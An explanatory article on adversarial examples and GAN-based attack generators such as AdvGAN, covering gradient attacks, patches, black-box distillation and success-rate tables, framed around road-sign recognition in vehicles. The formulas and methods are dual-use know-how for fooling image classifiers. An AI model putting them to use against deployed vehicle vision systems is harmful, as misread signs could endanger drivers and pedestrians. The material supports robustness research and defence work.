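# Adversarial examples generated with GANs and the safety of vision systems in vehicles

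## What is an adversarial example, and what is a GAN?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has deliberately altered or built so that the model misclassifies it, while a person still sees what it is. In the standard example, a faint pattern over a photograph of a stop sign makes the classifier output "speed limit", though any driver would still stop. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them can produce realistic synthetic images. The two ideas appeared in 2013 and 2014, and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both founding papers. Researchers later trained GANs to generate adversarial examples. This work matters to carmakers because driver-assistance systems use cameras and neural networks to find and read road signs.

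The weakness is older than deep learning. Researchers were already evading linear spam filters in 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Interest grew rapidly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that deep image classifiers have the same weakness and named the inputs that fool them "adversarial examples".

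### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, $x$. A grey-scale picture 100 pixels on a side gives 10,000 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). From $x$, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the logits together are written $Z(x)$. The softmax function converts them into values $F(x)$ that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The label is the class with the largest value, $C(x)=\arg\max_i F(x)_i$.

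Training usually measures how wrong an answer is with the cross-entropy loss, $L(\theta,x,y)=-\log F(x)_y$, where $\theta$ represents the network's weights and $y$ the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct class a value of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the value is 0.01. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction.

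Backpropagation also yields the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$. For the picture above, this gradient is another list of 10,000 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel brightens. Whereas training changes the weights, an attacker keeps them fixed and changes the image in the direction that increases the loss.

That gives a formal definition. Take an image $x$ that the model labels correctly. An adversarial example is an image $x'$ for which

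$$\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad C(x')\ne C(x).$$

The difference $\delta=x'-x$ is the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. The double bars stand for a distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compares attacks under the three distances that the field mostly uses. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance, and $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed. Researchers often write $\epsilon$ in 255ths because a digital image usually stores each value as one of 256 levels.

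None of these distances matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large $L_2$ distance, though nobody would notice the change. The inequality is a convenient stand-in for requiring that a person still sees the true class, and it works well for faint noise but badly for stickers.

### Four things it is easy to confuse with

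A classifier that misreads a muddy sign has made an ordinary mistake, because nobody went looking for an input that would fool it. Vassilev and colleagues put such plain inaccuracy outside the scope of their taxonomy. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is also a poor guide to how vulnerable a classifier is to adversarial examples. One of the small digit-reading networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked got only 1.54% of its test images wrong, yet they found an adversarial version of every image they tried.

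Random noise does far less damage than a computed perturbation of the same size. In the same experiments on handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed distortions of about 0.06, a sixteenth of that size, reduced accuracy to zero.

A poisoning attack corrupts the images or labels a model learns from, whereas an adversarial example is presented to the model after training and doesn't change it. NIST calls an attack that uses an adversarial example an evasion attack. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later presents the same pattern to the trained model.

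A deepfake is a synthetic picture or recording meant to deceive people, while an adversarial example is meant to deceive a model but not people. The distinction is somewhat blurred in practice. Vassilev and colleagues count among real-world evasion attempts more than 80,000 efforts in late 2020 to get past the face-recognition service ID.me, some with deepfakes and some with masks. A good deepfake would have fooled a human clerk too, so it falls outside the stricter definition of an adversarial example.

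### Computing the perturbation

The cheapest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel changes by exactly $\epsilon$, brighter where brightening raises the loss and darker where darkening does. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other perturbation within the same $L_\infty$ limit could raise it more. On handwritten digits with $\epsilon=0.25$, this single step gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network 89.4%. The digit images are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them easily after a change this large. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a step of 0.007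 changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to an example image.

A real loss surface bends, so a direction that is right at the start may be wrong a short way along. The natural repair is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues did this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016):

$$x_{N+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_N+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_N,y)\big)\big\},\qquad x_0=x.$$

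Here $\alpha$ is the small step, and the clipping moves any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the procedure as an instance of projected gradient descent (PGD). For each of a handful of test images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points inside the allowed region. The runs ended at different perturbations but reached nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. From these experiments on small images, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, though they did not rule out rare, isolated perturbations that raise the loss far more. PGD has become a common test for defences.

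The slower family of attacks turns the problem round. It fixes the wrong class $t$ that the attacker wants and looks for the smallest change that produces it. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013 with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS. Carlini and Wagner's version solves

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_p+c\,f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big),$$

while keeping every pixel of $x+\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\kappa=0$, $f$ falls to zero exactly when the logit of class $t$ catches up with all the others. The constant $c$ sets how much distortion the attacker will trade for progress towards the target, and the program searches for the smallest $c$ that still works. A larger $\kappa$ demands a wider winning margin, which makes the result more likely to work on other models as well. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they allowed up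 to 10,000 optimisation steps for each of 20 values of $c$.

They also compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network Inception v3 had classified correctly. The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of images on which the attack produced the intended result, however large a change that took. The second is the largest change to any pixel, averaged over successful attacks only.

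| Attack | Any wrong class | Random target class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100%; 0.004 | 2%; 0.064 | 0% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 100%; 0.004 | 99%; 0.01 | 98%; 0.03 |
| Carlini and Wagner, $L_\infty$ | 100%; 0.004 | 100%; 0.006 | 100%; 0.01 |

A change of 0.004 is one step on the 256-level scale that an image file uses for pixel values. A single gradient step and an invisible change were therefore enough to make this network give a wrong answer. Making it give one particular wrong answer took repeated steps and more time. In most comparisons, Carlini and Wagner's attacks ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none needed more than a few minutes per image. That is acceptable for one picture but far too slow for live video. A trained generator needs only a single pass, and this speed is a large part of its appeal.

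### Why such small changes are enough

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that deep networks had "blind spots", pockets of misclassified inputs that random sampling would almost never find. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simpler explanation, which is easiest to see in a linear model.

Let a classifier compute one score, $s=w\cdot x$, by multiplying each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adding up the products. Say it answers "stop sign" when the score is above zero. Let every weight be either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and let the attacker change each pixel by 0.01, which is between two and three grey levels out of 256. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, every pixel contributes $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$ in the same direction, and the score shifts by

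$$10{,}000\times0.01\times0.01=1.0.$$

If the sign of each change is random instead, the contributions have the same size but mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a typical size of $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times0.0001=0.01$. The aligned change moves the score a hundred times as far, though the picture looks equally untouched in both cases. The attack lowers an image's "stop sign" score from 0.5 to $-0.5$, while random noise leaves it near 0.5.

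In general the aligned shift is $\epsilon mn$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight and $n$ the number of pixels, while the random shift grows only with $\sqrt n$. More pixels therefore help the attacker, as long as the average weight does not shrink as the image grows. If a classifier spread a fixed total weight over more pixels, it would be no easier to attack at high resolution. The slogan that high dimensions cause adversarial examples leaves out this condition.

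This account explains why noise is harmless, why a one-step attack succeeds, and why plain linear classifiers are also vulnerable. It is less certain that it describes deep networks. Many of them consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the argument needs the original image and its adversarial version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test, which found that the two images lie on different pieces and that the path in the fast-gradient direction crosses significantly more joints than a path in a random direction. Carlini and Wagner, however, measured the target-class logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found it close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold, since the logit still changes almost linearly along a path that crosses many short pieces with similar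 slopes. But the literal claim that the network is one linear function around each image is false. The 2% in the table is further evidence against it, because iteration would gain nothing if the loss were linear over the distances involved.

The linear explanation also explains little about why the weights line up with patterns that mean nothing to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that maps an image to a number. With two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0$. It is robust if the correlation remains positive under the worst perturbation the attacker may apply, $\mathbb{E}[\inf_{\delta}y\,f(x+\delta)]>0$. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.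 If the data contain patterns that predict the label well but flip under tiny changes, an ordinary classifier will use them, and an attacker can flip them.

In their main experiment, they took training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and perturbed each one so that a standard classifier assigned it to some other class $t$. They then relabelled the picture as $t$. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each true class always received the same wrong label, so the features a person can see were consistently paired with the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried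 real information about the classes.

Ilyas and colleagues did not present this as a complete explanation. They cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that carry no such usable information, and Goh, who found that a small part of the 63.3% could come from visible features leaking through. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues disputed that these patterns are "useful", arguing that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

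In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights, then checked whether an adversarial example made for the original also changed the copies' joint output. If it did, the attack had used something in the data that every copy learns. If the output barely changed, the attack had exploited a quirk of one set of weights, which they call an adversarial bug. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on a standard network scored below 0.10, at or near the bug end of their scale. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Bugs are also fragile. In a separate test, flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes returned about 86% of highly non-transferable examples to their true label, while ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95% of the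 time.

The experiments used small images and two datasets, so the exact thresholds will not carry over to a car's camera, but the pattern is still relevant to vehicles. An attack on a road sign has to work despite changes of angle and light, and often on a model the attacker never saw. The evidence suggests that attacks on shared features are the ones that can meet both requirements.

### What the attacker knows and wants

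Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the training data, architecture and parameters. This is rarely realistic, but it is the right assumption for a worst-case test, and all the gradient formulas above depend on it. A black-box attacker knows little or perhaps nothing about the model, and at best can submit inputs and read the outputs. Some systems return a confidence value for each class, and the attacker can estimate a gradient from how these values change. Others return only the final label, so the attacker has to find the boundary between classes by trial and error. Recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries in either setting. A gray-box attacker falls between white-box and black-box, and might know the architecture but not the weights.

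An attack can also be untargeted, succeeding with any wrong class, or targeted, succeeding only with a class the attacker chose beforehand. The difference matters on a road, where reading a 50 limit as 120 has very different consequences from reading it as 60. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker's goal is met, and it means little without knowing the goal, the budget, and which images were counted. If a classifier is right on only 80% of clean images, an untargeted attacker who counts all of them has a 20% success rate before altering any image. Carlini and Wagner avoided this on ImageNet by starting only from images that the network had classified correctly.

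An attacker without access to the target model can use a transfer attack, which involves training or downloading a surrogate model, computing a white-box attack on it, and using the result unchanged on the target. Szegedy and colleagues saw partial transfer in their first experiments. Distortions made for one two-layer digit network raised the error of a slightly larger one to 6.6%, while distortions made for the larger network raised the smaller one's error to 20.3%. Stronger Gaussian noise caused no errors in either network. The shared-features account predicts roughly this partial transfer, since two models will share some brittle patterns and not others. Ilyas and colleagues tested the prediction on five architectures and found that those that learned best from mislabelled images made with one network were also fooled most often by attacks on that network.

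A patch drops the requirement that the change be faint. The attacker picks a bounded region, marked by a mask $m$ that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and replaces whatever is there with a pattern $p$:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the region the colours can take any printable value, so an $L_\infty$ limit is useless, and an $L_0$ count describes only the area. The patch is in plain view. It counts as an adversarial example because people still recognise the object it sits on, as with the black and white stickers on road signs that Vassilev and colleagues list among physically realisable attacks.

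### The contest inside a GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wanted a way to produce new images that look like those in a training set. Their generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a vector of random numbers, and outputs an image $G(z)$. Their discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a probability that it came from the training set. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on one quantity, which $D$ raises and $G$ lowers:

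$$\min_G\max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The first term rewards the discriminator for giving real images a high probability, and the second for giving generated ones a low probability. If it gives 0.9 to every real image and 0.1 to every generated one, $V$ is about $-0.21$, close to its upper limit of zero. If it cannot tell the two apart and gives every image 0.5, $V$ is $-\log4$, or about $-1.39$.

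The theory is short. Suppose the generator stays fixed, and write $p_g(x)$ for the probability density it gives to an image $x$. At each $x$ the discriminator has to maximise $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D+p_g(x)\log(1-D)$, and the maximum lies at

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

Substituting this into $V$ gives $-\log4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$, which the generator minimises. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero only when they are the same. The best possible generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs one half everywhere.

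The proof assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each change to the generator. In practice, training alternates between one small step for the discriminator and one for the generator, and it can fail in several ways.

Early on, generated images are poor and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. If it assigns them a probability of 0.01 of being real, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to its raw score is only 0.01 in size, so the generator receives almost no training signal when its images most need improving. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed this by having the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$, whose slope at the same point is 0.99. The equilibrium stays the same, but *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (2016) points out that the game is no longer zero-sum. Goodfellow later wrote in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*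 (2017) that the minimax version is mostly of interest because it is easy to analyse.

GAN training can also fail if the generator trains for too long without enough updates to the discriminator. The generator can then map many different latent codes to the same image, because the discriminator currently classifies that image as real. The 2014 paper calls this "the Helvetica scenario"; most people now call it mode collapse. An attack generator with this problem would produce much the same patch or perturbation whatever code it received.

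Gradient steps in a two-player game may never converge. In the toy game $V=ab$, one player changes $a$ to lower $V$ and the other changes $b$ to raise it. The equilibrium is at $a=b=0$, but if both players take small gradient steps at the same time, each round moves them slightly further from it in a widening spiral. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists current remedies, including extra discriminator steps, regularisation and altered generator losses, and classes them as practical methods rather than exact solutions of the game.

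The word "adversarial" has two meanings that share little beyond the idea of an opponent. In a GAN, the opponent is the discriminator, a second network that the same developer trains alongside the first, and usually nobody is attacked. In an adversarial example, the opponent is a person attacking someone else's finished model, which does not adapt during the attack. A GAN's picture of an imaginary face is not an adversarial example, and the fast gradient sign method makes adversarial examples without a GAN. Adversarial training, a defence in which developers train a classifier on attacked images, adds to the confusion. Mądry and colleagues write it as $\min_\theta\mathbb{E}[\max_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)]$, which has the same min-max form as the GAN game, but the inner maximisation chooses a perturbation for each image instead of training a network.

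Attacks such as AdvGAN are adversarial in both senses, because they train a generator against a discriminator and a target classifier at once. The attacker needs the target's gradients while training the generator but not afterwards, so researchers call these attacks semi-whitebox, between white-box and black-box.

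## How does a GAN learn to produce adversarial examples?

In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced AdvGAN, the founding method for images. They trained a generator to output a perturbation for any picture, so the attacker does the computationally heavy search once, during training, instead of repeating it for each picture. Hu and Tan had used a GAN to disguise malware a year earlier, but malware, unlike an adversarial image, does not have to look normal to a person.

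### Three networks and three losses

An ordinary GAN generator takes random numbers as input, whereas AdvGAN's generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ of the same size. Adding the two gives the attacked image $x'=x+G(x)$, which goes to two other networks. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that $x'$ is an unmodified original, and the target model $f$ classifies $x'$. Training updates $G$ and $D$ but leaves the weights of $f$ fixed, because $f$ represents someone else's finished product.

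The training signal is a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}.$$

The fooling loss is the score gap from Carlini and Wagner's attack with $\kappa=0$, where $t$ is the class the attacker wants:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_x\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}f(x')_i-f(x')_t,\ 0\Big).$$

The realism loss is the usual GAN contest, with originals on one side and attacked images on the other:

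$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}=\mathbb{E}_x\log D(x)+\mathbb{E}_x\log\big(1-D(x')\big).$$

The size loss charges for any perturbation longer than a limit $c$ that the attacker sets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}=\mathbb{E}_x\max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2-c\big).$$

Training updates the generator's weights to lower $\mathcal{L}$ and the discriminator's weights to raise it. The attacker chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which set how much realism and the size of the perturbation matter compared with fooling the target model.

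Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to read stop signs as "speed limit". Partway through training, an attacked image gets a score of 2 for "speed limit" and 5 for "stop", the best of the other classes. The perturbation has length 4 against a limit of 3, and the discriminator gives the image a 0.4 probability of being an original. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the generator's losses are

- fooling: $\max(5-2,0)=3$
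- size: $\max(0,4-3)=1$
- realism: $\log(1-0.4)=-0.51$

and the total is 3.49. (The generator has no influence over $\log D(x)$, so the sum leaves it out.) In their experiments Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a least-squares version of the GAN loss, which trains more stably. In its usual form it charges the generator the squared distance between the discriminator's output and 1. That is $(0.4-1)^2=0.36$ here, for a total of 4.36.

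Some rounds later, the scores might be 4.1 for "speed limit" and 4.0 for "stop", with a perturbation of length 2.8 and a discriminator output of 0.45. The fooling and size losses are now zero, so only the realism loss, at 0.30, still drives changes to the generator. With $\kappa=0$, widening the 0.1 gap between the scores would not lower the fooling loss, so the gap may stay small enough for a slight disturbance to the image to undo the attack.

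The weights matter because the generator can always leave the sign unchanged. Suppose the unchanged sign has a score gap of 10. Its fooling loss is then 10, its size loss is 0 and, if the discriminator can only guess, its realism loss is 0.25 before weighting. At $\alpha=1$, the total is far higher than the loss from attacking. At $\alpha=100$, an attack that the discriminator rates at 0.1 has a weighted realism loss of 81, while the unchanged sign has a total loss of 35, so the generator will tend to learn to output almost no perturbation.

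Fooling the classifier and producing realistic images also conflict in principle, so the generator has to fall short of perfect realism. If its attacked stop signs had exactly the same distribution as real ones, which is the ideal for a GAN, an accurate classifier would label nearly all of them correctly and the attack would fail.

The size loss penalizes large perturbations but does not forbid them. It also measures $L_2$ length, whereas Xiao and colleagues compared attacks under an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A penalty cannot guarantee such a limit, so an attacker who needs one also has to clip or rescale the output.

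### The training loop

*AdvGAN++* (2019), a variant that feeds the generator the target model's internal features in place of the raw image, sets out the loop line by line. With AdvGAN's inputs, one round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of training images (Xiao and colleagues used 128 at a time) and compute a perturbation for each.
2. Run the discriminator on the originals and the attacked images, and adjust its weights so that it tells them apart better.
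3. Run the discriminator and the target model on the attacked images, add up the three losses, and backpropagate through both networks to the generator.
4. Adjust the generator's weights, and only those, to lower the total.

Only step 3 needs the target model's gradients, which is why Xiao and colleagues coined the term "semi-whitebox". The practical advantage over a white-box attack is smaller than the name suggests, because anyone who had the weights long enough to train a generator could usually have copied them. The advantage matters mainly when the attacker has to generate adversarial examples on a device that cannot compute the target model's gradients, or cannot run the model at all.

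Each AdvGAN generator also learns only one target class, so an attacker who wanted to turn a sign into any of 40 others would have to train 40 generators. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021) criticises this and proposes AI-GAN, whose generator takes the target class as a second input.

### Attacking a model without its weights

Without the target's weights, step 3 is impossible. The attacker can instead train a surrogate model to reproduce the target's outputs, a technique called distillation, and attack the surrogate. Write $b$ for the black-box target, $f$ for the surrogate and $H$ for the cross-entropy between their outputs. In static distillation, the attacker submits ordinary images to $b$, records the class probabilities, and trains the surrogate to match them:

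$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_x\,H\big(f(x),b(x)\big).$$

The attacker then runs AdvGAN against the finished surrogate and uses the results on $b$.

Dynamic distillation repeats the process in rounds. In each round the attacker trains the generator and discriminator against the current surrogate, submits the new attacked images to $b$, and retrains the surrogate on those answers together with the ordinary ones:

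$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_x\,H\big(f(x),b(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\,H\big(f(x+G(x)),\,b(x+G(x))\big).$$

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* reports the success rates of targeted attacks on three digit classifiers (A, B and C) and two CIFAR-10 networks.

| | MNIST A | MNIST B | MNIST C | CIFAR-10 ResNet | CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
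| Success, semi-whitebox | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Success, black-box, dynamic | 93.4% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| Success, black-box, static | 30.7% | 66.6% | 87.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% |

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, dynamic distillation raised the attack's success rate from 10.3% to 78.5%. The likely reason is that a statically trained surrogate has learned to match the target only on ordinary images, so the generator can exploit quirks that the target doesn't share. Dynamic distillation corrects these quirks as they appear by training the surrogate on the target's outputs for the adversarial images.

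The static figure may be even worse than it looks, because about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images already belong to any given target class. If the count includes them, an attack that changed nothing would score close to 10%. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* used Carlini and Wagner's method as a transfer attack and reported success rates between 10.0% and 10.3% on four networks, which looks very much like this baseline.

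In dynamic distillation, the generator gets every gradient from the surrogate, so its images still have to transfer to $b$, although Xiao and colleagues describe the attack as not depending on transferability. Repeated queries to $b$ make the transfer much more reliable. Later generators such as *GE-AdvGAN* (2024) are designed to improve transfer by editing the gradients used in training.

Training the generator can take many queries to the target model. In a hypothetical attack with 10,000 images and 50 rounds, the generated images alone take 500,000 queries, each of which has to return probabilities for all classes. Recent query-based attacks need under 1,000 queries per image, so the generator in this example saves queries only after 500 images. A driver-assistance camera does not normally report class probabilities to someone showing it a sign, so an attacker would need the hardware on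 a bench or a good substitute for it.

### What the discriminator adds

Two other groups trained attack generators at about the same time without a discriminator. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, used a loss with two parts. One is the $L_2$ distance between the original and attacked images, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. The other is the distance between the target model's output on the attacked image and an edited copy of its output on the original. To make the copy, they set the target class to 1.5 times the highest value, left the other values alone, and rescaled everything to add up to 1. For example, if a classifier gives a handwritten 3 the values 0.80 for "3", 0.15 for "8" and 0.05 for "7", and the attacker wants a 7, the generator is trained to aim for 0.56 for "7", 0.37 for "3" and 0.07 for "8". The other classes stay in their original order,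 which Baluja and Fischer expected to keep the changes to the image small.

On digits, lowering $\beta$ from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one network's success rate, averaged over ten target classes, from 69.1% to 95.9%, but also made the digits visibly more distorted. On ImageNet, they trained 20 networks against the classifier Inception ResNet v2, one for each pairing of five designs with four target classes. The networks' success rates on 1,000 validation images ranged from 0.0% to 92.1%.

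The networks that redrew the whole picture were generally better at this than those that only output a perturbation. The perturbation networks had mostly learned to ignore the input and add nearly the same pattern to everything, such as a faint soccer ball in one corner. The attacks also transferred poorly between classifiers. A generator that fooled its own digit classifier 82.5% of the time fooled four others between 7.7% and 28.9% of the time. Training against three classifiers at once raised success on the two unseen ones to between 35% and 70%. Baluja and Fischer left adding a GAN discriminator for future work.

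Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, made the size limit strict. They multiplied the generator's output by

$$\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\|G(x)\|_p}\Big),$$

which shrinks any perturbation that exceeds $\epsilon$ to exactly that size. The generator then needs only a fooling loss, and there are no weights to balance. With a limit of 10 grey levels out of 255, their generators changed Inception v3's prediction on 98.3% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and VGG-16's on 80.8%. Targeted attacks on Inception v3 succeeded 89.1% of the time on average over ten randomly chosen classes.

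Poursaeed and colleagues also fed the generator one fixed random pattern instead of a photograph, so that it learned a universal perturbation, a single pattern to add to every image. Targeted success fell to 52.0%, but an attacker with such a pattern does not have to compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal pattern trained under an $L_2$ limit instead changed 93.9% of VGG-16's predictions and 52.2% of ResNet-152's, although ResNet-152 was not used in training. The researchers also tried adding a discriminator loss and reported that it "led to sub-optimal results", but gave no figures.

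Xiao and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST. They kept the $L_\infty$ limit at 0.3 and changed only the loss:

| Loss | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fooling, plus the plain $L_2$ length of the perturbation | 86.2% |
| Fooling, plus the size loss with its free allowance $c$ | 91.1% |
| Fooling, size and discriminator | 98.3% |

The free allowance raised the success rate by about 5 points and the discriminator by about 7. The discriminator's effect is surprising because a loss that rewards realism adds a constraint on the generator. One possible explanation is that a generator with only an $L_2$ budget makes a few large pixel changes, which the 0.3 limit then cuts off, while a discriminator discourages such changes. This is a guess, and the comparison covers one dataset of small grey digits. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the comparison as a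 preliminary assessment.

Later experiments have mostly suggested that the discriminator is of little use when the perturbation is small. In *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2021) argued that it is redundant in this case because the size limit already hides the attack from people. They also pointed out that a discriminator only makes images indistinguishable to another network, not necessarily to humans. When they trained AdvGAN against five networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it failed completely on three. ResNet-18's accuracy was 94.0% both before and after the attack.

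In those three cases, AdvGAN's attacked pictures scored as closer to the originals than those of any other method in the test, so the generator had probably learned to change almost nothing, as in the invented case with $\alpha=100$. AdvGAN worked well on the other two networks, and on one of them it beat Lu and colleagues' own method, reducing DenseNet-121's accuracy to 10.8%, compared with 19.2% for theirs. Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and better-tuned weights might have prevented the failures. But having to tune the weights separately for each target is a drawback of AdvGAN.

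Merrigan and Smeaton (2021), in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, ran a more direct test on a variant of AdvGAN++ that alters photographs of faces so that recognition software mismatches them. Removing the discriminator left success against the model they trained on at 0.98, cut training time from 20 to 15 minutes per epoch (one pass through the training images), and made training stable enough for a learning rate ten times as high. But when they blurred the attacked images, a simple defence, success fell to 0.59 without the discriminator and only to 0.87 with it. Results without the discriminator also got worse quickly as they allowed larger changes to the pixels.

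Merrigan and Smeaton concluded that the discriminator was not training the generator to hide its changes, because it gave every image, altered or not, a probability of about 0.5. That inference is weak, because GAN theory predicts the same output when the generator has succeeded in making altered images indistinguishable from unaltered ones. The blurring result suggests that the discriminator was useful, though that result comes from one pair of trained models.

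The clearest evidence that a discriminator helps comes from text, which has no pixel budget. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) describes a generator that writes film reviews to fool a sentiment classifier. Without discriminators, its success rate rose slightly, from 90.2% to 94.1%, but the share of valid outputs fell from 75% to 15%. The easiest way to make a classifier label a positive review "negative" is to write "bad" in it, which makes the review actually negative. Across these experiments, a discriminator seems to add little when a strict size limit already keeps the image recognisable, and a good deal when nothing else does. Stickers and whole synthetic signs have no such limit, since their colours are not restricted to small changes.

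Xiao and colleagues tested realism on people. They altered 100 ImageNet-style photographs to make Inception v3 assign each one a random wrong class, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01, and the attack succeeded every time. Fifty online workers then saw pairs of original and attacked images for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the attacked image in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give.

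A limit of 0.01 is only two or three grey levels, though. Carlini and Wagner's optimiser reached random target classes on the same network with a largest change that averaged 0.006, and people would probably have missed those perturbations too. The study did not compare the GAN with another attack, so it shows that the perturbations were invisible, but not that the discriminator was the reason.

### When does training pay for itself?

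To attack 1,000 images, Xiao and colleagues report under 0.01 seconds for AdvGAN, 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for optimisation. These times exclude the training of the generator. The number of images $N$ at which the generator overtakes an attack that works on each image separately is

$$N=\frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{attack}}-t_{\text{generator}}},$$

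where $T_{\text{train}}$ is the training time and the other two are times per image. Suppose training takes one hour. For a comparison with PGD, the table below borrows timings from *AT-GAN* (2019), which describes another generator for MNIST digits.

| Alternative to the generator | Time per image | Generator's time per image | Images needed to recover one hour of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | over 10.8 s | under 0.01 ms | under 334 |
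| PGD | 1.8 ms | 0.2 ms | 2.25 million |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.06 ms | under 0.01 ms | 60 to 72 million |

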